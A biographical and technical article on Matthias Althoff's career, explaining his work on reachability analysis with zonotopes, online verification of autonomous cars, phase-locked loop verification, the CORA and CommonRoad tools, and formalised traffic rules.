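# Matthias Althoff: his career from a doctorate on reachability analysis to the Cyber-Physical Systems professorship at TU Munich

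## Studies and doctorate at TU Munich, 2001 to 2010

Matthias Althoff is a German engineer and computer scientist who works on mathematical guarantees that cars, robots and power grids stay safe. He studied and earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he has been a professor since 2013. His TUM profile, *Prof. Dr. Matthias Althoff*, lists his field as cyber-physical systems, which tightly couple computation and physical behaviour, such as autonomous vehicles, smart grids and medical robots.

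The coupling makes such systems hard to check. Position, speed and temperature vary continuously, so there is always another starting state between any two, and no finite list of tests covers them all. Simulation can reveal that a system is unsafe, but even ten thousand runs without an accident don't prove that it is safe. Formal verification aims to show safety by proving that a mathematical model of the system meets a specification in every case the model allows.

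Althoff does this with reachability analysis. The reachable set of a system contains all states it can get into from given starting states, under every allowed input and disturbance. If that set never touches an unsafe region, the model is safe. Althoff's doctoral thesis, *Reachability Analysis and its Application to the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars* (2010), gives the example of a chemical plant where the unsafe region is every temperature above a liquid's boiling point. Exact reachable sets can be computed only for a few simple classes of system. For other systems, one computes an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and may contain other states. If this larger set misses the unsafe region, the true set does too, but if it touches the region, the result is inconclusive because the overlap may lie outside the true set. Most of the work therefore goes into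 keeping the over-approximation close to the true set without making the computation slow.

### From helicopter blades to cars

Althoff began his diploma course in mechatronics and information technology in October 2001. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he spent April to December 2005 at Virginia Tech in Blacksburg as a research scholar under Mayuresh Patil in the Department of Aerospace and Ocean Engineering. His diploma thesis from that stay, *Nonlinear Dynamics and Control of Integrally Actuated Helicopter Blades*, deals with blades in which internal actuators deform the blade directly. This work was separate from his later subject, verification, but continued alongside it for some years, and papers with Patil appeared in 2006, 2011 and 2012. Still, like most of what he has studied since, a flexible blade with a controller is a physical system with nonlinear dynamics and a computer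 in the loop.

In January 2006 Althoff started a doctorate under Martin Buss at TUM's Institute of Automatic Control Engineering. He worked within Cognitive Automobiles, a collaborative research centre funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). The centre's researchers wanted cars that could perceive traffic, infer other drivers' intentions and plan accordingly. Althoff's part was to work out whether a car's plan was safe to carry out.

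Olaf Stursberg contributed a lot to the doctoral work. In the foreword to the thesis, Althoff thanks him for advice and discussions, "especially at the beginning of my research". The publication list in the *Curriculum Vitae* has thirteen papers from 2007 to 2010 by Althoff, Stursberg and Buss alone. Buss was the first examiner of the thesis and Stursberg, by then a professor in Kassel, was the second, so both had co-authored much of the work they examined.

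*Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars using Verification Techniques* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2007) already contained the central idea of verifying online, which means checking the car's planned manoeuvre while it drives, for the current situation only. The check covers the next few seconds and then starts again with new sensor readings. This makes the problem much smaller, because nobody has to prove the car safe for all the traffic it might ever meet.

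In June 2009 Althoff received the Best Poster Award of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, where he had presented work every year since 2007. He submitted his thesis on 22 February 2010, and the faculty accepted it on 7 July with the grade summa cum laude.

### Computing reachable sets with zonotopes

A computer needs some way of storing a set of states, and the obvious way, listing the corners, fails quickly. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so with 100 state variables the list would never fit in any memory. Althoff uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₑ, the generators, and it stands for the set

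{c + b₁g₁ + … + bₑgₑ : each bᵢ in [−1, 1]}.

A zonotope can be built up in stages. Sliding the point c back and forth along g₁ gives a line segment, and sliding that segment back and forth along g₂ gives a parallelogram. Each further generator extends the shape in one more direction, and the result is always symmetric about c. In this form, a box in 100 dimensions takes one centre and 100 vectors.

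Zonotopes also suit the two operations used constantly. Applying a matrix to the whole set means multiplying the centre and each generator by it. Adding two sets (every point of one plus every point of the other) means adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators.

Linear systems are fairly easy to handle with zonotopes. Suppose the state x changes according to dx/dt = Ax + u, where A is a known matrix and the input u is unknown but stays within a known set. With no input, a state x becomes e^(Ar)·x after a time step of length r, so a single matrix multiplication moves the entire zonotope forward. But a collision can happen between two time steps, so the method has to cover those moments too. Althoff computes the set at the end of the step, encloses the starting and end sets in one convex shape, and enlarges that shape a little because real trajectories curve. He then adds whatever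 the input could have contributed and repeats the process for the next step.

Each addition lengthens the list of generators. Enclosing the zonotope in a simpler one shortens the list, but the excess this introduces carries into all later steps and grows. For linear systems, Althoff adopts an ordering of the computation, found by earlier researchers, that avoids this. On a single-core desktop PC, 125 time steps for a system with 100 variables took 2.05 seconds. His own contribution to the linear case concerns systems whose matrix A is also uncertain, for instance when each entry is known only to lie in some interval.

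In an example with invented numbers, a car starts between 0 and 1 m along a straight lane at a speed of 20 to 22 m/s, and accelerates at anything between −8 m/s² (hard braking) and 2 m/s². After one second, it is furthest back if it started at 0 m with 20 m/s and braked fully, which puts it at 0 + 20 − 4 = 16 m. It is furthest ahead if it started at 1 m with 22 m/s and accelerated as much as it could, which puts it at 1 + 22 + 1 = 24 m. All other cases fall in between, so the reachable positions run from 16 to 24 m.

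The zonotope arithmetic gives the same answer. Each state is a pair (position, speed). The starting set has centre (0.5, 21) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). One second of driving adds the speed to the position, which moves the centre to (21.5, 21) and changes the second generator to (1, 1). The acceleration is −3 ± 5 m/s². If it stays constant over the second, it shifts the centre to (20, 18) and adds a generator (2.5, 5). The position is then 20 ± (0.5 + 1 + 2.5), which is 16 to 24 m.

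A planner in another vehicle can extend that stretch at both ends to allow for the car's length. One second from now, the car will be inside the extended stretch, so a plan that keeps clear of it at that moment is safe at that moment. A plan that passes through the 20 m mark might not end in a crash, but the planner can't rule one out. The moment half a second from now needs its own set. The guarantee also depends on the bounds being correct. If the car can in fact brake at 9 m/s², it might be at 15.5 m, and the guarantee no longer holds.

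Althoff proves that two runs are enough to find the range of positions and speeds a car can reach on a straight road, one with full braking from the lowest starting values and one with full acceleration from the highest. This shortcut does not work for nonlinear systems in general. For those, he replaces the true dynamics with a linear approximation around a well-chosen point and uses the second derivatives of the dynamics to compute an upper bound on the error. He then treats the error as an additional unknown input in the linear computation, so the computed reachable set still contains every true trajectory.

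This is circular, because the size of the error depends on the size of the reachable set, and the reachable set depends on the error. Althoff therefore fixes in advance how much error he will accept, computes the set under that assumption, and checks that the actual error bound stays within the accepted amount. If it doesn't, he splits the set in two and repeats the computation for each half. Splitting takes up most of the computing time. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test case, the computation took 18.91 seconds from a small starting set and 97.19 seconds from one four times as wide in one direction. The number of variables matters less here than how nonlinear the dynamics are. A chain of 100 connected water tanks needed no splits, because its dynamics are only mildly nonlinear, and took 35.78 seconds.

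Hybrid systems add jumps between modes. A thermostat is one, with its heater either on or off. A car can be another: Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Sicherheitsbewertung von Fahrstrategien kognitiver Automobile* ("Safety assessment of driving strategies of cognitive cars", 2008), gave each vehicle four modes, namely standstill, accelerating, top speed and braking. Within a mode the continuous methods carry over unchanged. The difficulty comes at the switch, where one has to cut out the part of the reachable set that meets the switching condition, and a piece cut from a zonotope is generally no longer a zonotope. Althoff converts to another representation, makes the cut, and encloses the piece in a fresh zonotope, with some surplus each time. The moment of switching is itself uncertain, and that uncertainty adds up from one switch to the next. His example with six rooms and two thermostat-controlled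 heaters took 16.8 seconds. (He later made reachability computations like these available in a software package, CORA.)

### Crash probabilities

The thesis mostly does not apply these methods directly to traffic, because they would classify too many ordinary situations as unsafe. When two cars pass each other in opposite directions on a straight road, either driver could swerve into the other, so the reachable sets overlap and the analysis classifies the situation as unsafe. A car that avoided every such situation would hardly ever move. Althoff and colleagues had already called a yes-or-no answer unsatisfactory for judging driving strategies, and they added a probability of collision.

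The probabilities come from Markov chains. A Markov chain consists of discrete states and a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, where the next state depends only on the present one. Althoff divides the range of a vehicle's possible positions and speeds into small cells and treats each cell as a state. The table takes a long time to compute, but this is done beforehand. On the road, the software predicts where another vehicle may be by multiplying the current probabilities by the stored table once per time step. It does this for every vehicle it detects and uses the overlap with the autonomous car's own plan to compute the probability of a collision in each time interval.

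The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Althoff puts the practical limit at three to five variables. He therefore assumes that vehicles follow paths along their lanes, which leaves only two variables in the chain, position along the path and speed. A fixed distribution describes how far a vehicle strays sideways from the path.

In the 2008 article, Althoff and colleagues derived the transition table from reachable sets, so it included every possible movement. In his thesis, Althoff instead filled the table for cars from random simulations, which gave more accurate probabilities but could miss a rare transition. He accepted this because he could already determine whether a collision was possible with the two-run shortcut. He needed the chain only to estimate how likely a collision was, and where the two results conflicted, he assumed a low probability.

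The driver model is the system's weak point. A second Markov chain generates the drivers' acceleration commands, using rules of thumb for speed limits, bends, crossings, lane changes and the vehicle in front. Althoff had no suitable recordings of real traffic and writes that he had not yet compared these rules with real data. The crash probabilities therefore depend on the rules as much as on the traffic, and unlike reachable sets, they provide no guarantee. The thesis also includes a method for linear systems that gives a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of being in an unsafe state, even with more than 100 variables, but it doesn't apply to the vehicle model, which is nonlinear.

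### The comparison with random simulation

An obvious alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, which means simulating the scene many times with random starting values and random driver behaviour and counting the crashes. Alexander Mergel, a bachelor student whom Althoff supervised, did much of the work of comparing the two approaches, and the result was mixed.

The Markov chain did somewhat better than random runs at predicting where a vehicle will be. In a test with one car on a straight road, Althoff measured how far each predicted distribution lay from a nearly exact one. With cells of 1.25 m by 0.5 m/s, the Markov chain had an error of 0.036 for position and 0.013 for speed, against 0.062 and 0.025 for 10,000 random runs. The Markov chain took 0.417 seconds, while the random runs took 0.578 seconds with a closed formula for the car's motion and 3.44 seconds when the computer solved the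 equations numerically. Coarser cells of 5 m by 2 m/s cut the Markov chain's time to 0.030 seconds but made it much less accurate.

Monte Carlo simulation was clearly better at computing crash probabilities, which was the goal. In a scene where the autonomous car closes in on a slower one, 1,000 random runs came very close to the exact answer in 0.321 seconds. The fine-celled Markov chain took 0.919 seconds to cover the same time intervals and was less accurate.

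An example from the thesis shows part of the reason. Two cars drive one behind the other at exactly the same speed, so they can't collide. Over half a second, the rear car's front bumper has a 1/3 probability of being in a certain 5 m stretch of road, and so does the lead car's rear bumper, but they are never there at the same time. A method that treats the two as independent multiplies the probabilities and gives a crash probability of 1/9. Storing speeds in the collision table as well would reduce the error, but it would easily make the computation a hundred times slower, and Althoff decided against it. He recommends Markov chains for planners that use predictions of where other vehicles are likely to be, and Monte Carlo simulation for calculating only the probability of a crash.

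### The MUCCI drive

The last test used data from real vehicles. MUCCI, short for Munich's Cognitive Car Innovation, was an Audi Q7 that the Cognitive Automobiles project had converted to drive itself. It had cameras that detected lane markings and a laser scanner that detected other vehicles. Althoff had the Matlab programs rewritten in C++ for the experiment so they could exchange data with the car's other software.

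The drive took place at the University of the Bundeswehr in Neubiberg, near Munich. A human-driven car led, followed by MuCAR-3, an autonomous car built by that university, and then MUCCI. MuCAR-3 overtook the human-driven car, and MUCCI closed the gap. Throughout the drive, the software predicted the other vehicles' movements 5 seconds ahead. Each prediction took about 0.1 seconds with one vehicle in view and about 0.15 seconds with two, 30 to 50 times faster than real time.

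The rehearsed overtaking manoeuvre on a test site showed that the computation was fast enough and worked with the car's other software, but a single test like this could not establish whether the predictions were right. Althoff writes that the cars could not yet drive properly in real traffic, so he could not check the predicted behaviour against that of ordinary drivers.

### What the thesis left open

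Althoff openly acknowledges the limitations of his methods in his conclusion. Even for linear systems, users still had to choose the time step and other settings by hand. If the parameters are uncertain, the computed set can grow without limit although the real system is stable. For strongly nonlinear systems, the set has to be split so many times that only small systems are feasible, and frequent switching between modes makes the sets too loose to be useful. In traffic, the assumption that everyone follows the centre of a lane fails when a lane is blocked, and even for one car following another, he had found no satisfying way to model the interaction with Markov chains. The whole assessment also assumes that the sensors detect every relevant vehicle.

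Two of his suggestions for later work mattered more than the Markov chains. He proposed that the car should always look far enough ahead to cover the planned manoeuvre and a second one that would bring it to a safe state, such as a standstill where stopping is allowed. Normally the car would only check that it could carry out the second manoeuvre, without doing so. He also noted that when vehicles know each other's plans, the reachable sets become small enough for plain yes-or-no verification to work after all. When the faculty accepted the thesis, he had already been at Carnegie Mellon University for four months. He later tried online verification on a real car there.

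## Carnegie Mellon and TU Ilmenau, 2010 to 2013

In March 2010, Althoff became a postdoctoral researcher in electrical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, under Bruce Krogh. A year later he also joined the Robotics Institute, with John Dolan as his second adviser, and he held the joint post until March 2012. Two National Science Foundation projects paid for the work. In his CV, Althoff lists them as *Computational Modeling and Analysis for Complex Systems*, which covered his whole stay, and *An Architecture Approach to Heterogeneous Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which he joined in September 2010. He also spent the last four months of 2010 on a smaller project about verifying self-healing analog and radio circuits.

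Althoff worked with Krogh on systems that switch often between modes, a problem he had left open in his thesis. He and Dolan also tried out online verification on a test track.

### Phase-locked loops

The method in the thesis adds some overestimation to the reachable set at every switch. This is tolerable for a few switches, but a phase-locked loop goes through thousands.

A phase-locked loop is a circuit that keeps a fast signal in step with a slow reference signal. Mobile phones, satellites and microprocessors contain them. In *Formal Verification of Phase-Locked Loops Using Reachability Analysis and Continuization* (2011), Althoff, Rajhans and colleagues verified one with a 27 MHz reference and a 27 GHz output. A divider slows the output by a factor of 1,000, and a detector compares the result with the reference. If the reference is ahead, a charge pump pushes current into capacitors,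 which raises their voltage and speeds up the oscillator. If the reference is behind, the pump draws charge out. The pump runs only during the lag between the two signals, so it switches on and off in every cycle. The loop counts as locked once the two signals stay within 0.1 degrees of each other, which can take about 2,000 cycles.

Althoff and his co-authors first tried two existing tools, PHAVer and SpaceEx. The over-approximations grew so fast that neither tool could show locking, even in simple cases that can be proved by hand.

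Their solution, which they named continuization, replaces the switches with uncertain numbers in an otherwise linear model. For example, Althoff, Le Guernic and Krogh (2011), in *Advances in Reachability Analysis with Applications to Safety Verification*, considered a braking truck whose steering controller changes its settings at 30 and at 20 m/s. While the truck's possible speeds lie on both sides of 20 m/s, the computation keeps the set of possible states undivided and allows for every setting between the two used above and below that speed. Once all possible speeds are below 20 m/s, it returns to a single setting. The method works only if the state doesn't jump at the switch, and it suits systems that behave similarly on both sides.

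In the phase-locked loop, the uncertain number comes from how long the pump runs. That time equals the gap between the signals divided by the rate at which the lagging signal advances, which depends on voltages with known bounds. With the paper's bounds, a gap of a tenth of a cycle keeps the pump on for 3.65 to 3.73 nanoseconds of a 37-nanosecond cycle.

Althoff and colleagues use the fact that the pump's effect is nearly proportional to its running time, and therefore to the gap, which is itself one of the state variables. They write the effect as the gap multiplied by a factor with known bounds. Treating the pump as "perhaps on" during the uncertain stretch would combine every state with every possible switching time, although each state has only one, and the surplus of impossible combinations would grow. The same formula holds when the gap changes sign, because the current changes sign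 too. A whole cycle, including the switches, becomes multiplication by a matrix with a few uncertain entries, plus some added inputs, which zonotopes handle well.

The circuit also has to stay locked, and no simulation can run forever. So after the set first meets the locking condition, the computation continues for another 100 cycles and then encloses the set in a box. It continues from the whole box until a later set lies entirely inside that box. After that, the states can't leave the sets computed from the box, so if all of those sets meet the locking condition, the loop stays locked indefinitely.

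The analysis proved that this loop always locks within 2,039 cycles, for any initial gap, for starting voltages within 0.01 V of their intended values and for pump currents within 1% of theirs. The proof split the initial gaps into five ranges, each of which took between 43 and 55 seconds on a laptop. One cycle of reachability analysis took 27 milliseconds, compared with 24 for one cycle of an ordinary Matlab simulation. A faster simulator took only 2 milliseconds per cycle but would have to run thousands of times to sample the possible cases.

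It is a little unclear how tight the bound is. For the largest gaps, the analysis guaranteed that the state enters the final box within 1,845 cycles, while the slowest of 30 random simulations took 1,271. Part of the difference must be overestimation, and part may be slower cases that the 30 runs missed. The model also leaves out the saturation of a real charge pump, so some computed voltages reach an implausible 10 V. The proof applies only to this simplified model of the circuit. Engineers can compare it with a detailed transistor model, but the methods of the time could not guarantee that it covers all of the detailed model's behavior.

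The paper won the William J. McCalla best paper award of the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design (ICCAD). Althoff dates the award to November 2011 in his CV, while TUM gives 2012 on his profile page. The CV is almost certainly right, since the paper was on the 2011 programme and IEEE CEDA, a sponsor of the award, says it goes to papers from the current year's conference. Althoff, Rajhans and colleagues published a revised version in *Communications of the ACM* in 2013.

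### Verifying a plan while the car drives

Dolan had been responsible for driving behaviours on the Carnegie Mellon team whose car, Boss, won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars. In April 2011 Althoff presented online verification, which he was working on with Dolan, as the next step. In the case study at that stage, a car met a wrong-way driver while travelling at constant speed along a path of circular arcs, which kept the dynamics linear. Althoff and Dolan published the full version, *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, in 2014, when Althoff was back in Munich.

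First, any ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, which is a path with a time for every point on it. The system then adds a braking manoeuvre that ends with the car standing in a safe place. Without it, a plan could be free of collisions up to its last moment and still leave the car where no steering or braking can prevent a crash. Next, for each hundredth of a second, the software computes the area of road that the car might occupy and the areas that other road users might occupy. The car adopts the plan if its area never overlaps the others and never leaves the road.

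Otherwise it keeps to the plan it already has, which ends in a verified stop of its own. Each new plan branches off the old one at a point that the car reaches only when the check is over, so the car never drives on an unchecked plan. It brakes to a standstill only if it repeatedly fails to find a new safe plan. If it sets off with one verified plan, it always has one. Althoff has since used the term fail-safe trajectory for such a verified backup, and in TUM's list of his papers it first appears in 2016, in a title with Silvia Magdici. (He also pursued the checking itself further, as "just-in-time verification" under a European grant.)

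No car follows its plan exactly, so the area the car itself could occupy has to be computed. In a hard swerve, it can stray from the planned path by more than a metre. A fixed safety margin that wide would be simpler than a reachable set, but it would keep the car from creeping through a narrow gap between parked vehicles. A reachable set is wide during the swerve and narrow in the gap. Althoff and Dolan computed it for a model with seven variables, including position, heading, speed and front-wheel angle, together with the controller that steers the car back towards its plan.

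They changed the thesis method, which splits the set whenever the linearisation error exceeds its allowance, because splitting would make the computing time unpredictable on the road. Instead, the software enlarges the error from the previous time step by a factor of 1.8 and uses that as the new allowance. If the allowance turns out too small, the software stops and rejects the plan as unsafe, even though the plan may have been safe, so that the car gets an answer on time.

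The model for other vehicles is simpler, because the car can't measure their weight or tyre properties, and their drivers' decisions matter far more. After t seconds, a vehicle that can accelerate at no more than a m/s² in any direction must be within ½at² metres of where it would have been at constant velocity. At 7 m/s², that means 3.5 m after one second and 14 m after two. Traffic rules shrink the area further: vehicles don't reverse, leave the road, cross into oncoming lanes, or accelerate beyond a set percentage above the speed limit. Leaving out a rule only makes the area larger, so the car becomes more cautious and the proof still holds.

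### The Cadillac test

The test car was a Cadillac SRX that the Robotics Institute had converted as a successor to Boss. Althoff and Dolan tested it at Robot City, a former steel site in Pittsburgh, where it changed lanes and changed back at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). It drove the manoeuvre 14 times on tarmac with potholes and loose patches and 13 times on a better stretch. The obstacle and the two other vehicles were simulated because a failure could otherwise have caused a real crash.

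The computation allowed for errors of 6 cm in each position coordinate, 0.15 degrees in heading and 0.06 m/s in speed, and for disturbances from the damaged surface. On a laptop, it took 4.2 seconds for a 7.5-second manoeuvre. Computing the areas for other vehicles took a few hundredths of a second. These times are short enough for planned driving, but if a child steps into the street, verification has to finish within about 0.1 seconds. For such cases, Althoff and Dolan proposed storing a few evasive manoeuvres and their verification results in advance.

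They worked through three versions of the scene. When the second vehicle started 110 to 120 m along the road, the areas never overlapped, and the car could pass the obstacle. When it started at 85 to 95 m, the check failed, and the car had to follow its earlier plan and stop behind the obstacle. The last version began like the first, but after 5.9 seconds the other vehicle strayed into the car's lane. The software then stopped assuming that this vehicle would keep to its lane, so the area it could occupy spread across the road. The car planned to brake, and the check confirmed that it would stop before the other vehicle could hit it.

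### What "legal safety" covers

In that last scene the car may still get hit. Althoff and Dolan guarantee "legal safety", which means that the car does not cause a collision. The guarantee doesn't cover crashes that someone else causes, such as when a car stuck in a traffic jam is hit from behind.

Even this guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. The sensors detect all road users that matter, though their measurements may be inaccurate.
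2. The models contain all real behaviour that the car must allow for in order not to cause a crash.
3. The bounds on noise and disturbances contain every value that occurs, or every value up to a stated probability such as 99.999%. In the second case the guarantee is only probabilistic too.
4. Other road users obey the traffic rules until the car detects a violation. After that, the software no longer relies on the broken rule for that road user.

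In the Pittsburgh drive, the bounds on position and heading fell well short of 99.999%. They came from the manufacturer's figures and cover 99.7% of readings, so about one reading in 370 would lie outside them. The fourth assumption also leaves a gap, because the software treats a driver who swerves without warning as law-abiding until the swerve has begun.

Althoff and Dolan call their approach formal because it is rigorous "within the mathematical framework provided by the models". They accept that the proof is about equations, and they add uncertainty to the model until it covers the real car's behavior. When they compared the model with the recorded lane change, position and heading matched very well, but the turning rate and wheel angle were slightly off because the model has no steering delay. A somewhat larger disturbance set can account for such errors. They proposed extensive test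 drives in which engineers widen the bounds each time they observe a disturbance outside them, but left these drives for later.

This is a reasonable answer, though it makes testing necessary again. Engineers have to test only a few physical quantities instead of every traffic situation, but no number of test drives can prove that the next pothole won't exceed the bounds. The answer also doesn't help when the sensors miss a pedestrian.

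### Ilmenau

In April 2012 Althoff went to TU Ilmenau in Thuringia as a lecturer in computer science and automation. From June 2012 to September 2013 he was an assistant professor there ("Juniorprofessor" in German, according to TUM) and headed the automation engineering group. He taught two courses in automation engineering and one on discrete event systems, which change state only when an event occurs, such as a machine starting or a part arriving.

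His main co-authors on cars in this period were Daniel Heß and Thomas Sattel. Heß also supplied the formula in the paper with Dolan for the outer edge of the area another vehicle could occupy. The three worked on emergencies, where swerving often works better than braking. In the 2011 talk, Althoff, Le Guernic and Krogh put the speed above which swerving is better at √(8aw), where a is the greatest possible acceleration and w is the width of the vehicle. With a = 7 m/s² and w = 1.8 m, that is about 10 m/s (36 km/h). Heß, Althoff and Sattel compared controllers for following a planned path in such situations, and the figure of more than a metre for a hard swerve comes from that comparison. They also asked whether collision avoidance systems should use yaw stabilisation, which keeps a car from spinning. A 2014 paper deals with verifying a library of short standard manoeuvres that a planner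 can combine into a longer drive.

In his own 2013 paper, on "conservative polynomialization and non-convex sets", Althoff returned to the splitting that had taken up most of the computing time in his thesis. A zonotope is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points, but nonlinear dynamics can bend a set until it is no longer convex. For example, a system that turns each number b between −1 and 1 into the point (b, b²) produces an arc through (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any convex set around the arc must also contain (0, 1), so if that point is unsafe, the check fails even though the system never reaches it. Splitting the arc into short pieces helps, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

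Althoff replaced the linear approximation with a polynomial one, and the zonotope with a shape whose formula can also contain squares and products of the factors bᵢ. Such a shape can represent the arc exactly, as b times (1, 0) plus b² times (0, 1), and the computation needs much less splitting, or none.

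## Grants, software and research at TU Munich, 2013 to 2024

In October 2013 Althoff returned to TUM as assistant professor for cyber-physical systems in the Department of Computer Science. Grants largely determined what his new group worked on. His CV from about 2015 lists nine doctoral students and names the grants that funded eight of them; the ninth worked at Bosch. Three were funded by SMART-E, an EU training project in manufacturing robotics in which he was a principal investigator from November 2013. His publication list has no papers on robot arms before 2015 and three from that year, each written with one of these three students.

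Althoff continued earlier work with two DFG grants. As principal investigator, he received 235,000 euros for the formal verification of collision avoidance systems in cars, from April 2014 to March 2017. A system that brakes or swerves for the driver has to act before a collision becomes unavoidable, so its designers need to know when that is. Over-approximating the set of collision-free positions a car could reach also helps here, because if even the enlarged set is empty, no evasive manoeuvre exists.

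The second grant, for smart grids, gave Althoff's own group 207,000 euros from January 2015 to December 2017. Althoff was again principal investigator and applied together with Olaf Stursberg, according to the DFG's project page *Lehrstuhl für Robotik, Künstliche Intelligenz und Echtzeitsysteme*. Power grids need a different kind of model. Differential equations describe how the generators' rotors speed up and slow down, but every computed state must also satisfy algebraic equations, because the power flows in the network have to balance at every instant. Althoff and Krogh had extended reachability analysis to such mixed systems in a 2014 paper.

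### UnCoVerCPS

Althoff coordinated *Unifying Control and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (UnCoVerCPS), by far the largest of the early projects, from January 2015 to December 2018. The EU gave it 4.9 million euros, of which 508,000 went to his group. The university partners were Grenoble (Université Joseph Fourier), Kassel and the Politecnico di Milano. The industrial partners were Bosch, General Electric's research centre in Garching, the French software company Esterel Technologies and the British firm R.U. Robots. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the Spanish research organisation Tecnalia provided test cars.

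In a 2016 talk, *Unifying Control and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Althoff explained the need for online verification by counting traffic situations. He allowed 20 values for each variable and assumed up to five lanes with three variables each, up to ten other vehicles with four each, and eight variables for the car itself. That makes 63 variables and 20⁶³, or about 9 × 10⁸¹, situations, which is more than the atoms in the universe and too many to check one by one. A single reachable set can cover infinitely many states, but one wide enough to cover all these situations would almost certainly overlap an unsafe region.

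In the same talk he described verification as a safety net. He said developers can build the main driving software "playfully", letting it learn and behave in surprising ways, as long as a separate controller that uses only verified emergency manoeuvres can take over.

UnCoVerCPS also took up the test drives that Althoff and Dolan had left for later. The project called this work conformance testing. Engineers record how the real system behaves and check whether the model could have produced that behavior. The researchers reported in *Unifying Control and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, on the EU's research database CORDIS, that they had applied this method to the DLR and Tecnalia cars.

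The two cars also negotiated lane changes by radio. Burgin, Pérez and colleagues describe the method in *Report on Application Simulation Data and Experimental Results* (2018). A car planning to change lanes requests a stretch of the other lane for a certain time. If the second car accepts, its planner treats the stretch as an obstacle and brakes to stay out of it. DLR's car first did this with a simulated partner, at up to 16.7 m/s (60 km/h), and then with Tecnalia's car, which ran different software. In the joint drive, the cars reached no agreement at the first obstacle because the leading car blocked the gaps, but they succeeded later.

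Other trials had less to do with cars. In Garching, the Milan group controlled a battery so that a small grid with solar panels would draw a predictable amount of energy from the main grid. Their guarantee was only probabilistic, because a worst-case bound on sunshine would not be useful. Bosch and Althoff tested a mobile robot that predicted where pedestrians could go, and found that it moved through large groups of people much more efficiently than with existing methods.

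The industrial partners had mixed experiences. The consortium dropped its wind-turbine case after a project review, and General Electric left at the end of 2017, when it closed the Garching centre. Engineers at R.U. Robots wanted a food-assembly robot that could work beside people without a cage. Althoff, Pérez and colleagues (2019) write in the project's *Final Report on Dissemination and Exploitation* that the firm had assumed "somewhat naively" that it could wrap the safety system around the robot's existing controls. But large parts of the trajectory planner and the low-level controllers would also have to meet a strict standard for safety software. The firm could do that for its own robot but not, in the near future, for another manufacturer's. It estimated that a marketable product would take another 24 to 30 months and at least £4 million, and it had found no investor.

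This is a problem for the safety-net idea. The mathematics holds however unreliable the main planner is, but the software that carries out the emergency manoeuvre has to work, and in an ordinary robot that software is hard to separate from the rest.

The partners counted 123 conference papers and 26 journal articles. Esterel extended its design software to mixed discrete and continuous systems, and the extension went into a commercial product, Twin Builder.

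### CORA, CommonRoad and shared tests

UnCoVerCPS also funded work on CORA, the Continuous Reachability Analyser, a free collection of Matlab programs. A user enters the equations of a system, its possible starting states and the bounds on its inputs, and CORA over-approximates the set of states the system can reach up to a chosen time. Users can replace zonotopes with other shapes without rewriting the rest of the computation.

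The 2015 version of CORA came with a single example, a bouncing ball. By 2018, users could describe a large system with many modes as a group of smaller systems running in parallel. For example, ten thermostats, each either on or off, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combined modes. The user describes each thermostat separately instead of listing every combined mode, and CORA computes the combined equations as needed.

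Goran Frehse in Grenoble worked on SpaceEx, one of the two tools that had failed on the phase-locked loop in 2011. SpaceEx was more mature and easier to use than CORA but could handle only linear systems. During UnCoVerCPS, the two groups transferred CORA's zonotope methods to SpaceEx, which could then verify nonlinear systems. CORA also became able to read SpaceEx models.

Since 2014, Althoff and Frehse have also organised a workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH), where researchers present tools and industrial test problems. From 2017 it included what they called a friendly competition. Reviewers routinely ask how a new tool compares with existing ones, and the competition provides common problems for comparing them. In 2018, 24 tools took part in seven categories, and Althoff led the category for linear systems. A separate team reran the submitted code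 to check the results. The prize, sponsored by Bosch, went to another group's tool, JuliaReach.

CommonRoad, which Althoff leads, provides shared test problems for motion planners. When each group tests its planner on its own traffic scenes, a good result may come from an easy scene rather than a good planner. Each CommonRoad problem combines a traffic scene with a vehicle model and a cost function that scores the solution, so different groups can work on exactly the same task.

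Researchers also use CommonRoad for other purposes. *CommonUppRoad* (2024) describes how to translate CommonRoad scenes, and CommonRoad's checks for collisions and leaving the road, into input for the verification tool UPPAAL. UPPAAL could then find safe plans by search, although the computing time grew exponentially with the number of time steps.

### Traffic rules as formulas

The "legal safety" of the Pittsburgh work depends on traffic rules, but legislators write rules for people. German drivers, for example, must normally keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. A computer needs a number. If the car drives at v, the vehicle ahead at a lower or equal speed w, both can brake at a, and the car reacts after a delay d, the distance has to be at least

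v·d + v²/(2a) − w²/(2a).

For a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s behind one travelling at 20 m/s, with a delay of 1 s and both braking at 8 m/s², this gives 30 + 56.25 − 25 = 61.25 m. The statute specifies neither the delay nor the braking value, so somebody has to choose them. Whether a court would accept the choice is a legal question.

Althoff published his first paper on formalised traffic rules, which dealt with accountability, with Albert Rizaldi in 2015. Once the rules are written as formulas, a program can check whether a car broke any of them during a recorded drive. He then led a DFG project on formalising and analysing traffic rules jointly with Tobias Nipkow, a TUM computer scientist known for the proof assistant Isabelle, and Eric Hilgendorf, a law professor in Würzburg.

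### Robots that verify themselves

The work on robot arms that began with SMART-E led to a paper in *Science Robotics* in June 2019. In *Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification*, Althoff, Giusti and colleagues presented IMPROV, a kit of joints and links. Factories could rebuild a robot made from such a kit for each new task, but normally an expert would have to reprogram it and prove its safety again every time.

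Each IMPROV module stores its own dimensions, mass and other physical data. After assembly, the control unit collects the data, builds a model of the whole arm and generates the controller from it. The standard way of describing a robot arm's geometry sometimes allows several descriptions of the same arm. A program can't choose between them as a person can, so the researchers added rules that leave only one. "Self-programming" refers only to controlling the arm's movement, so users still have to specify the task.

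The safety check follows the same scheme as in the car, with a fail-safe trajectory that stops the arm. A person may touch the robot only when it is still.

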